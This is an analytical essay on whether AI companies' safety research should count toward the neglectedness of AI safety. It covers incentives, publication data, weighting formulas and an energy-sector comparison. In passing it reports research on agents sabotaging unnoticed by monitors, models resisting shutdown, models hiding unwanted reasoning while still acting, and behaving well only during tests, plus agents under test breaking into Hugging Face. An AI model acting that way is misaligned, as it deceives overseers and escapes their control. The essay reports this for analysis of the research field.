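Some research topics create risks for the companies that pursue them. Publishing a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public, and documenting how its models can fail may make it harder for a company to fight a negligence claim. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear who is responsible if systems from several companies interact badly, so each company has less reason to prevent the problem.

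Having many papers on a topic doesn't always mean it is being studied well. Companies need safety evaluations to satisfy regulators and customers, but they benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, since a tester who wants repeat business may be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore see value in government and charitable funding for evaluations, no matter how much evaluation companies do themselves.

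### Topics that companies have taken up since 2024

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, but saw little reason to expect growth in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which lists each company's teams and papers, suggests these predictions were mostly right but too pessimistic about model organisms.

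Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have teams dedicated to AI control, a field in which they previously had no papers. Anthropic's SHADE-Arena, for example, tests whether an AI agent can commit sabotage without a monitor noticing. The idea came largely from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising.

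Work on honesty and power-seeking has also grown. Anthropic has compared techniques for making models honest and for detecting their lies, while Google DeepMind has studied why some models resist shutdown. Anthropic's honesty study used deliberately dishonest models, so it is also model-organism research.

OpenAI has investigated emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The nonprofit Truthful AI reported the effect first. OpenAI published its work even though the finding is awkward publicity for a company that sells models.

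Google DeepMind is also turning to outside researchers for work on multi-agent safety. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in grants, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google's charitable arm. The grants are for work such as building realistic test environments and studying how large groups of agents behave. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, market forces will solve some of the problems in multi-agent safety, but others will "fall through the gaps". Delaney and colleagues had argued something similar.

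Safety by design shows less sign of change. Most of the company papers that Arb Research lists for 2025 study current kinds of models rather than alternatives to them. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme made company interest less critical for this topic, at least before the programme changed direction.

The newer topics haven't changed the overall balance much. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers, mostly at AI companies, adjust how models behave through further training, and this training also improves products. It estimates that 5 to 50 people across the whole field work on control.

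These topics also remain rare at academic conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety, of which 45 were about multi-agent safety, nine about control and five about model organisms. Conference papers are an incomplete record, though, because much safety research appears only as blog posts or preprints.

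### Fewer papers, more citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used keywords and then an AI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. This category is broader than the one in the 2024 study because it includes bias, privacy and the effects of products in use.

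Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the figures below credit each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Safety and reliability share | 17% | 12% |
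| Citations per paper, all generative AI | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses | 4% | 6% |

The companies wrote 37% of the safety papers in this sample, but their share of the wider literature is much smaller. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the 2,328 conference papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most a tenth of them.

However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%, even after accounting for topic. The companies' true lead may be larger, because the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations.

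Companies citing each other can explain little of this. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers are biased towards citing other industry-funded work, but only by about 2%. A more serious problem is that citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how much it reduces risk. For example, people who care only about usefulness will still cite a training method that makes chatbots both safer and more useful.

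Strauss and colleagues worry most about what happens after a model is released. Company research concentrates on alignment and testing, mostly before deployment. Only 4% of company papers deal with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. The share for universities is only slightly higher, at 6%, so this looks like a gap in the whole field more than a failing of companies in particular.

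The differences are larger within particular areas. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, while the companies published eight. The universities published 28 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and the companies published 24, even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Customers quickly notice a product's mistakes, so the companies' relative interest in accuracy is consistent with the incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe.

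Both percentages come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which miss any paper that uses different words. The study also excludes system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. Arb Research says that OpenAI's system cards run to 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work.

Published research can also be a poor guide to what companies do. They run filters on customers' conversations all the time, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering.

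### Is the safety share of company research rising?

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that is about safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then used the safety probability to classify each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

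The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which is surprising given Anthropic's reputation for safety. But the results can't be used to rank the companies, because the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and Finke calls the connection between the measurement and what it is meant to measure dubious.

The decline in Anthropic's safety share is especially doubtful. A reader commented on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. A company's safety share can also fall without any cut in safety research. If a company published 10 safety posts every year while its other posts rose from 10 to 30, its safety share would drop from 50% to 25%.

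The main weakness is treating every item equally, when one post might report a year's work by a large team and the next a small experiment. OpenAI's blog averages about six posts a year in this sample, so two or three posts can change its share substantially. It is also easier to get a paper into DeepMind's index than a post onto a company's front page. Finke suggests using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors or some other measure of effort.

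Better weights would not correct for unpublished research. Another reader noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which inflates the safety share of their published work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. This reader thinks the important figure is safety's share of research on frontier language models, which public data can't provide.

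### Published, shared between companies, or private

Published work includes software as well as papers. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool for auditing models, and a set of tools for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Anyone can use both without the company's permission.

Google DeepMind's recent paper "Distributional AGI Safety" considers the risk that advanced abilities could emerge from groups of AI agents rather than from a single model. The Cooperative AI Foundation names it first among three papers that inspired the $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety, so a company's analysis has helped to shape a programme for outside researchers. Google DeepMind is also a partner in the call, so the example is not fully independent. The funders have so far adopted a research agenda rather than a tested method.

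Companies can also share findings with each other without publishing them. Several leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that exists partly to help companies cooperate on safety. Delaney and colleagues list competition law, the effort of coordinating across organisations and reluctance to discuss trade secrets with a rival as obstacles. How much companies share privately is unknown. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the findings, so outsiders could also learn from them.

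Everything else stays inside the company. It may still make that company's own models safer, but a researcher elsewhere could spend months rediscovering it.

### Why a company keeps a result to itself

Competition is one reason companies withhold some safety research, because some methods make a model both safer and more capable, and publishing them helps rivals. Delaney and colleagues expect competition to affect research on honesty, because a model that makes fewer false statements is easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may have held back research for competitive reasons. However, the drop covers all generative AI research, not just safety research, and companies seem to publish safety work more readily than capabilities work.

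Security can be a better reason for secrecy, because someone who knows how a company defends its model can look for a way around the defence. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private for this reason, so the ten papers they found probably understate how much of it companies do. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish.

Companies may also leave results unpublished because turning an internal result into a paper takes researchers' time, and the team that needed the answer already has it. A negative result or a minor improvement may never seem worth writing up, even if publishing it would save another group from trying the same thing.

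Strauss and colleagues also point to legal risk, because detailed records of how people use a model might reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulative behaviour that could lead to a lawsuit. Keeping such records private protects the company but not its users, whereas keeping a defence secret can protect both.

### What outsiders cannot do

Most outside researchers can send questions to a commercial model and study its answers. They usually can't inspect its internal workings, which interpretability methods require. They also can't see how it behaves with millions of other people. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the company has users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model and the results of internal tests. They conclude that independent verification of safety claims is "nearly impossible".

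Universities also lack the compute for some safety research. To test whether a new training method makes a model safer, researchers would ideally train the same model with and without it, but doing this with a frontier model is far too expensive for a university. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* predicted in 2024 that safety researchers who need that much computing power would have to work for the companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) likewise argues that universities find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest results that depend on private models.

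Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, reduce the problem. Arb Research notes that most leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, but not the training data. Delaney and colleagues also point out that progress in interpretability doesn't require the largest models. But a result from an open model may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT, and only someone with access to those models can check.

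In one recent case, outsiders could not check Anthropic's account of how it monitors its own AI agents. The company reported that its monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026, but that rate doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless or how many harmful ones got through. A low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed many harmful actions. An outsider would need a sample of the decisions, including ones the monitor allowed, to estimate either number.

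Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access. Verified academics would get limited samples of data, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would also get some legal protection, because companies would otherwise have little reason to take part. This access would help outsiders study models in use, but it wouldn't give them the compute to repeat a company's training experiments.

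### How this compares with energy companies

The IEA's account of corporate spending suggests that energy companies also favour research close to their products. Long-term work with no obvious product, such as safety by design, is as hard for an AI company to justify to its investors as basic research is for a battery maker.

However, outsiders can check an energy company's claims more easily than an AI company's. A rival can buy a battery and measure how much charge it holds. Outsiders can sometimes detect even deliberate cheating. Volkswagen's cars emitted less in official tests than on the road, where anyone with the right equipment could measure their emissions. Delaney and colleagues compare this cheating to an AI system that behaves well only during safety tests. With AI, a dangerous failure might occur once in millions of conversations, and usually only the company has enough data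 to find it.

Energy companies can also use patents to publish an invention while stopping competitors from copying it for a time. Patents probably protect AI training methods less well, because a rival could use one inside its own data centre without anyone noticing. That makes secrecy more attractive to an AI company. Public funders can counter this by requiring the research they fund to be published, as at the FORGE geothermal laboratory. A company that pays for its own safety research faces no such requirement.

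## Should company safety work count toward neglectedness?

Company safety work should count toward neglectedness because the problems companies have already solved leave less for outsiders to do. But spending on it should usually be counted at less than the full amount, since some of the work mainly improves products and some of the results never leave the company. The right weight depends on the topic, and it makes no difference for a few topics because companies spend almost nothing on them.

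### Full weight, no weight or something in between

The case for counting company work in full is that returns diminish with the total amount of work done, whoever paid for it. If researchers take the most promising problems first, a charity that arrives later has to choose from the rest. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to mass immunisation of children, which it considers extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for new donors because governments and large foundations already pursue it. Coefficient Giving's criteria for biomedical grants also combine public and private funding. Neither example involves AI, but the argument doesn't depend on the field.

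The opposite position leaves out work that isn't aimed at the problem. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that about 400 people (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000) worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Hilton excluded wider AI safety and ethics work that might help indirectly, as well as engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. Members of company safety teams could still count. By contrast, people who quote the total of charitable grants as the size of the field exclude companies, often without arguing for the exclusion.

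80,000 Hours expects direct and weighted counts to give roughly the same answer, as long as the estimates of neglectedness and tractability use the same method.

Company money affects an 80,000 Hours neglectedness score more than a staff count would suggest. The organisation scores dollars and people separately, then uses the lower score, since that is where most of the resources are. The roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 staff count would give AI safety about 5.9 points. The $400 million that governments and charities spent on research that year would give it 4.8, and the broad total of $2.6 billion, which includes company spending, would give it 3.2.

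### Work that would happen anyway

If commercial pressure would produce this work in any case, that is a reason to count it, although some object that people trying to do good should ignore it for the same reason. Outside funding adds to whatever companies do, so the more certain their work is, the less of the problem remains for outside funders to solve.

Suppose a company will certainly finish a test for sabotage by AI agents next year. If a charity pays for the same test now, the test will be ready one year earlier. The charity would overvalue its grant if it assumed the test would otherwise never exist.

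The objection is stronger for someone deciding whether to join the company. If the company would have hired an equally good replacement, the new employee adds little, however useful the team's work is. But the team's research is still part of the work being done in the field.

80,000 Hours similarly allows for work that others will do. Its rules of thumb for neglectedness include asking whether markets or governments will solve the problem, and whether someone else would step in. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* applies this reasoning to training on human feedback. Such methods make models more useful and therefore easier to sell, so market incentives might already be enough to pay for them.

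This argument is strongest for failures that customers can see. Few people would buy a house-cleaning robot that tried to disempower its owner, so its maker has a strong reason to prevent obvious misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours doubts that this incentive would be enough if an advanced system could hide its goals. A company under pressure to release a model might then sell one that only looked harmless.

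Why companies neglect a topic also matters. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if others have bad reasons for it. A company might ignore a risk because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers, which leaves an opening for a charity. It might also ignore a method because its researchers tried it and it failed, in which case the lack of spending isn't a reason to fund it.

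### Work that serves products

Company safety work should count according to how much of it bears on the risk, whatever the company's motive. A method that prevents a catastrophe does so even if its inventors developed it to sell subscriptions. If a company spends $100 million on human feedback and a tenth of the benefit is a lower risk of losing control over AI, $10 million should count toward the total for that risk.

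Motive can still affect which problems people choose. A team that has to improve the next product will tend to pick problems it can solve before the launch. That may justify giving its work a low weight, but only because of what the team produces, not because of the team's motive.

The fraction of company safety work that counts also depends on how narrowly someone defines the problem. Work on human feedback should get a high weight if the problem is "stopping chatbots from giving harmful answers", but perhaps a very low one if it is "preventing AI systems from seizing power". Switching from the first definition to the second would make AI safety look more neglected even if spending stayed the same. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this.

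Anthropic's 6% figure already leaves out projects that advance safety and capabilities equally. Giving that figure a low weight because so much company research serves products would therefore discount some of the same money twice.

### Results that stay private

Secrecy reduces the value of a result to other developers, but not its value for the company's own models. A simple formula captures the difference. Let q be the share of the total risk that comes from the company's own models, and let a be the fraction of the possible benefit that reaches everyone else. The weight is then

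w = q + (1 − q)a.

If a company accounts for 30% of the risk and shares nothing, its work gets a weight of 0.3. If half of the possible benefit reaches other developers, the weight rises to 0.65. (Both figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of q for any company.)

The formula also deals with duplication. If two companies each spend $50 million secretly developing the same defence, and each accounts for 30% of the risk, their combined $100 million counts as $30 million. A single public version that cost $50 million and protected only those two companies would also count as $30 million.

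An outside group that rediscovers and publishes a secret result isn't wasting all of its money either. In this example, the developers responsible for the other 40% of the risk would get the defence for the first time. Secret work therefore crowds out published work less than its cost suggests.

### Work that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research could do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours describes the concern that methods such as human feedback make models more capable as well as safer. If so, extra work on them would bring the safety benefits sooner but leave less time to prepare for more powerful systems. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this applies to all technical safety research, and some approaches carry much less of this risk.

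Research can also do harm by giving false reassurance. OpenAI researchers found that training a model not to think about unwanted actions could lead it to hide those thoughts while still taking the actions. A company that relied on this training would have a product that looked safer but was harder to monitor.

Suppose $100 million of company work helps as much as $30 million of purely protective research, but also speeds up capabilities enough to cancel out $50 million of such research. The company work then has a net weight of −0.2. This weight reasonably describes the work's effect on the world, but it doesn't work in the 1/R rule. If outsiders spent $600 million and companies spent $3 billion, a weight of −0.2 would make R zero and the next dollar infinitely valuable, and a weight of −0.3 would make R negative.

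Harmful work makes the problem bigger but doesn't make the field less crowded. The harm should therefore go into the estimate of importance, while the helpful part stays in R, with a weight of 0.3 in this example. An outside dollar could then be worth more because of what companies do, even though they have taken some of the best research opportunities.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

AI companies can drop their safety commitments, and several recently have. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic ranked first of the nine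 companies, with a C+. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Their safety grades rely heavily on judgement, but it is easier to check whether a company has dropped a written commitment.

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives outsiders little guarantee that the company will maintain its safety budget. In thezvi's reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and won't slow development on its own. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. A trust set up to protect the company's mission will have more power once enough founders leave, but thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance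 than for AI safety.

However, a promise to pause isn't research spending, and a company could abandon the promise and still hire more safety researchers. Anthropic's compute bill has grown so quickly that its safety research has probably grown too. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* attributes Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly to its output around 2023, but it counts posts, not money. The clearest withdrawal of research is still OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team.

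A company may cut its future spending on safety, but the findings it has already published will stay available even if it closes the team that produced them. 80,000 Hours suggests considering how a field's resources are likely to change as well as what it has today, which here means forecasting company budgets.

Any discount for unreliable funding should apply to other funders as well as companies. ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition, and CAISI stopped publishing regular assessments. Charitable grants financed by the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended when the exchange collapsed in 2022.

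### The earlier dispute over academic research

People who choose between causes had a similar debate about universities. Academics do far more AI research than the organisations dedicated to AI safety, and some of their work helps with safety even though they have other goals. Those who favoured counting this work concluded that AI safety was less neglected than it appeared.

The calculation multiplies a very large field by a series of small overlaps. Suppose that 100,000 academics work on AI. Of these, 80% work on capabilities and 10% on the safety of current systems. Suppose also that 5% of the capabilities work improves current safety, and that 10% of all work on current safety will help with much more advanced AI. The equivalent number of relevant academics is

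100,000 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1) × 0.1 = 1,400.

If each academic contributes 80% less than a dedicated safety researcher, together they count as 280 people, which would add 70% to Hilton's total of 400. All the inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. For example, halving the last overlap would halve the number of academics.

Critics replied that the hardest parts of alignment need focused attention, so people working on something else will rarely solve them. They also suggested comparing results instead of guessing how productive each academic is. If dedicated researchers had done 70% of the useful work, for instance, the academics in the example would count as 171 people, a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.2.

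Hilton made three estimates of the number of technical researchers. The first, based on a database of people and organisations, gave an average of 196, and another gave 267. The highest, 580, adapted work by Gavin Leech and included relevant academics inside and outside computer science. Using 580 instead of 196 changes a problem's neglectedness by less than one point on the 80,000 Hours scale. Hilton likewise thought that revising an earlier estimate from 300 people to 400 didn't seem substantially relevant to decisions. More recently, 80,000 Hours has estimated that a few thousand people work on major AI risks.

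Counting academics also doesn't necessarily change how AI safety ranks against other problems, because most fields benefit from neighbouring research. Solar power, for example, has benefited from work on computer chips. AI safety falls in the ranking only if it gets more help of this kind, relative to its size, than the alternatives do. That is quite likely, because the field has so few dedicated researchers.

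The dispute ended in something close to a compromise, in which indirect work can count at a discount as long as the tractability estimate covers the same mix of work. Company safety teams have a stronger claim to be counted than most academics, because they work on safety deliberately and have access to the models that might cause the harm.

### An invented example with three weights

Suppose outside funders spend $0.6 billion a year on AI safety research and companies spend $3 billion (both figures are invented). The 1/R rule then gives the value of an extra outside dollar.

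| Weight on company work | R | Relative value of an extra dollar | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.6 billion | 6 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | $1.5 billion | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | $3.6 billion | 1 | 2.9 |

Someone who ignores company safety work would value a grant six times as highly as someone who counts it in full. But this difference is only about 1.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, too small to determine how problems rank on its own. The weight given to company work can therefore change how much a funder would pay for a project without changing which problem ranks first.

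The two methods that 80,000 Hours allows give similar answers here. Doubling direct effort would add $0.6 billion to a weighted total of $1.5 billion, a 40% increase. If progress follows the logarithm of resources, that increase would achieve about 49% as much as doubling everything. Counting only direct work and reducing tractability to 49% of its original level puts the value of the next dollar at about 2.9, compared with 2.4 under the weighted method. Without the tractability adjustment, counting only direct work would give 6.

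If a company might withdraw, a funder should average the value of an extra dollar across the possible outcomes instead of calculating it from the average budget. Suppose, in the same example, there is an even chance that all company safety work will stop next year. An extra dollar will be worth 6 if it stops and 2.4 if it continues, for an average of 4.2. Using the average value of R, $1.05 billion, would give only 3.4, which gives too little weight to the dollar's higher value if company money disappears.

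### A crowded topic and an empty one

A single total for AI safety hides large differences between topics. The next table divides the same invented spending figures into three topics, with company work weighted at 0.3 in each.

| Topic | Outside funders | Companies | Weighted R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | $0.10 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Interpretability and evaluations | $0.45 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.75 billion |
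| Multi-agent safety | $0.05 billion | $0 | $0.05 billion |
| **Total** | **$0.60 billion** | **$3.0 billion** | **$1.50 billion** |

If the topics were equally important and tractable, an extra dollar for multi-agent safety would be worth 14 times as much as one for human feedback. The weight on company work doesn't affect the value of the multi-agent dollar, because there is no company work on that topic. For human feedback, R rises from $0.1 billion at a weight of zero to $2.1 billion at a weight of one. Funders who disagree about how to weight company work could still agree on a grant for multi-agent safety.

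In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Ace (2023) recommend judging neglectedness by solution for this reason. They point out that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of this would help people survive if prevention failed. Research on growing food without sunlight could therefore be very neglected even though the wider problem isn't.

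People can easily misjudge neglectedness. For example, Linsefors and Ace also describe rainforest protection as a neglected response to climate change. A commenter replied that climate philanthropists fund natural solutions better than almost anything else. Another warned that when nobody works on a topic in a well-funded field, there may be a good reason, because many people have had the chance to work on it.

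Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that a great solution to a second-tier problem could be better than an average solution to a top one. But he thinks that problems differ more in effectiveness than solutions do, and that specific solutions are too narrow to plan a career around. The best solution may change within a few years, whereas someone can spend 10 or 20 years preparing to work on a broad problem. A charity making one-year grants can respond to gaps more quickly, so it has more reason to divide the field finely.

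A neglected topic also matters more if work on other topics can't replace it. Two methods for supervising advanced models might do the same job, in which case neglecting one would be a small loss. But if safety requires both well-behaved individual models and stable interactions between them, research on human feedback can't make up for a lack of multi-agent research.

### How companies react to outside money

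A grant for safety work might cause a company to spend less on it, though the analysis so far has assumed that company spending stays fixed when outsiders add money. Suppose a company funds safety work to protect its brand and prevent lawsuits. It will keep adding money until another dollar of safety work is worth no more to the business than another dollar of capabilities research. If a charity pays for the same safety work, the company gets the benefit for free and can move some of its own money elsewhere.

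The net effect depends on how much the company cuts and on what that work was worth. If companies cut 40 cents of work with a weight of 0.3 for each outside dollar, the loss is 12 cents and the net gain is

1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, or 88 cents.

The next table shows this result alongside other possible reactions.

| Reaction to an extra outside dollar | Net gain if company work has a weight of 0.3 | Net gain if it has a weight of 1 |
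|---|---|---|
| Companies cut 40 cents | $0.88 | $0.60 |
| No reaction | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Companies add 40 cents | $1.12 | $1.40 |

At a weight of 0.3, the company's reaction changes the result by only 12% in either direction, far less than the choice of whether to count company work at all. But 0.3 might be too low for the work that companies cut. A company would drop whatever the grant had made unnecessary, which could be much more useful than its average safety project. If the charity and the company were paying for nearly identical work, the work cut should have a weight close to one, and the net gain would fall to about 60 cents.

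The company might also move the money it saves to capabilities work. If each dollar moved this way undid 50 cents' worth of safety work, moving 40 cents would undo 20 cents' worth and reduce the net gain from 88 cents to 68 cents.

A related argument is that visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more worried about AI, which leads to more safety work. As accidents then become rarer, concern fades and effort falls again. Outside funding that prevents small, visible failures might therefore reduce the effort that others would have made. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Supporters of the argument think the attack gave AI companies a much stronger commercial interest in safety.

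Letting accidents happen would still be reckless. Some do serious damage, and a system that hides its intentions may give no warning at all. Even when there is a warning, people may not respond. 80,000 Hours worries that they could get used to minor failures and become complacent about the danger. But the argument hardly applies to some research, such as work on verifying an international treaty on AI, which neither replaces what companies sell nor hides the failures of current models.

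There is also good reason to expect companies to spend more after an outside grant. A small group can show that an idea works, which makes investing in it less risky for a company. Companies took up AI control and emergent misalignment after outside groups had worked on them, although they might have reached these topics on their own.

Outside scrutiny might have a similar effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Companies showed little or no interest at first, but five of the nine completed the latest survey. Tegmark has an obvious stake in this conclusion, and answering a survey is much easier than changing a research budget.

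Training grants are more complicated because they also help companies hire researchers. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic was probably the world's largest employer of AI safety talent in 2024, after adjusting for skill, although it had less than half of the total. When a company hires trainees, this adds to safety work if they would otherwise have left the field, but only moves it from nonprofits to companies if they would have joined a nonprofit. Leaving companies out of the count would make such a move look like a loss of safety research, even if the researcher carried on with the same project.

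No one seems to have directly measured how AI companies' safety budgets respond to outside grants. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the UK's Alignment Project is consistent with public money attracting company money, but OpenAI might have cut the same amount from its own research. The evidence on crowding out in energy is mixed. A proper test for AI safety would need company budgets by topic before and after a grant, ideally including a topic that narrowly missed getting a grant, for comparison. Companies don't publish these figures. Until they do, a funder can reduce the risk of displacing company spending by choosing work that companies have little reason to pay for.

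### Weighting energy companies in the same way

These rules also apply to energy. Carmakers would improve their batteries anyway, which is a reason to count that research. The share of research that is relevant to the problem might be large for batteries and small for a more comfortable electric car. A company that publishes its results deserves more weight than one that keeps them private. For someone concerned about climate change, research that makes oil cheaper to extract might do harm, and that harm belongs in the estimate of importance instead of R.

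The same rules can give different numbers for the two fields. Governments spend $55 billion a year on energy research, while companies and venture investors spend about $187 billion. By the corresponding broad count, governments and charities spent $0.4 billion on AI safety in 2025, and companies spent $2.2 billion.

| Weight on private energy research | Weight on company AI safety work | Energy ÷ AI safety |
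|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 140 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 74 |

Energy companies might deserve the higher weight because patents make their inventions public and rivals can test their products. On the other hand, the failures of frontier models can often be studied only on a frontier model, which might justify giving AI companies the higher weight. Adjusting the weights for these reasons could change the ratio by a factor of about two, which is less than the uncertainty about how much companies spend on AI safety.

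Some energy research topics are also much more neglected than others. Carmakers fund a lot of vehicle research, whereas next-generation geothermal power depended almost entirely on governments until the 2010s. A funder considering a geothermal test well in 1990 wouldn't have needed to decide how to weight company spending, because so few companies were drilling. Todd makes a similar distinction within climate change today. He doesn't think climate change should be the top priority for people focused on existential risk, but he would like 1–5% of their effort to go to its most neglected and promising solutions.
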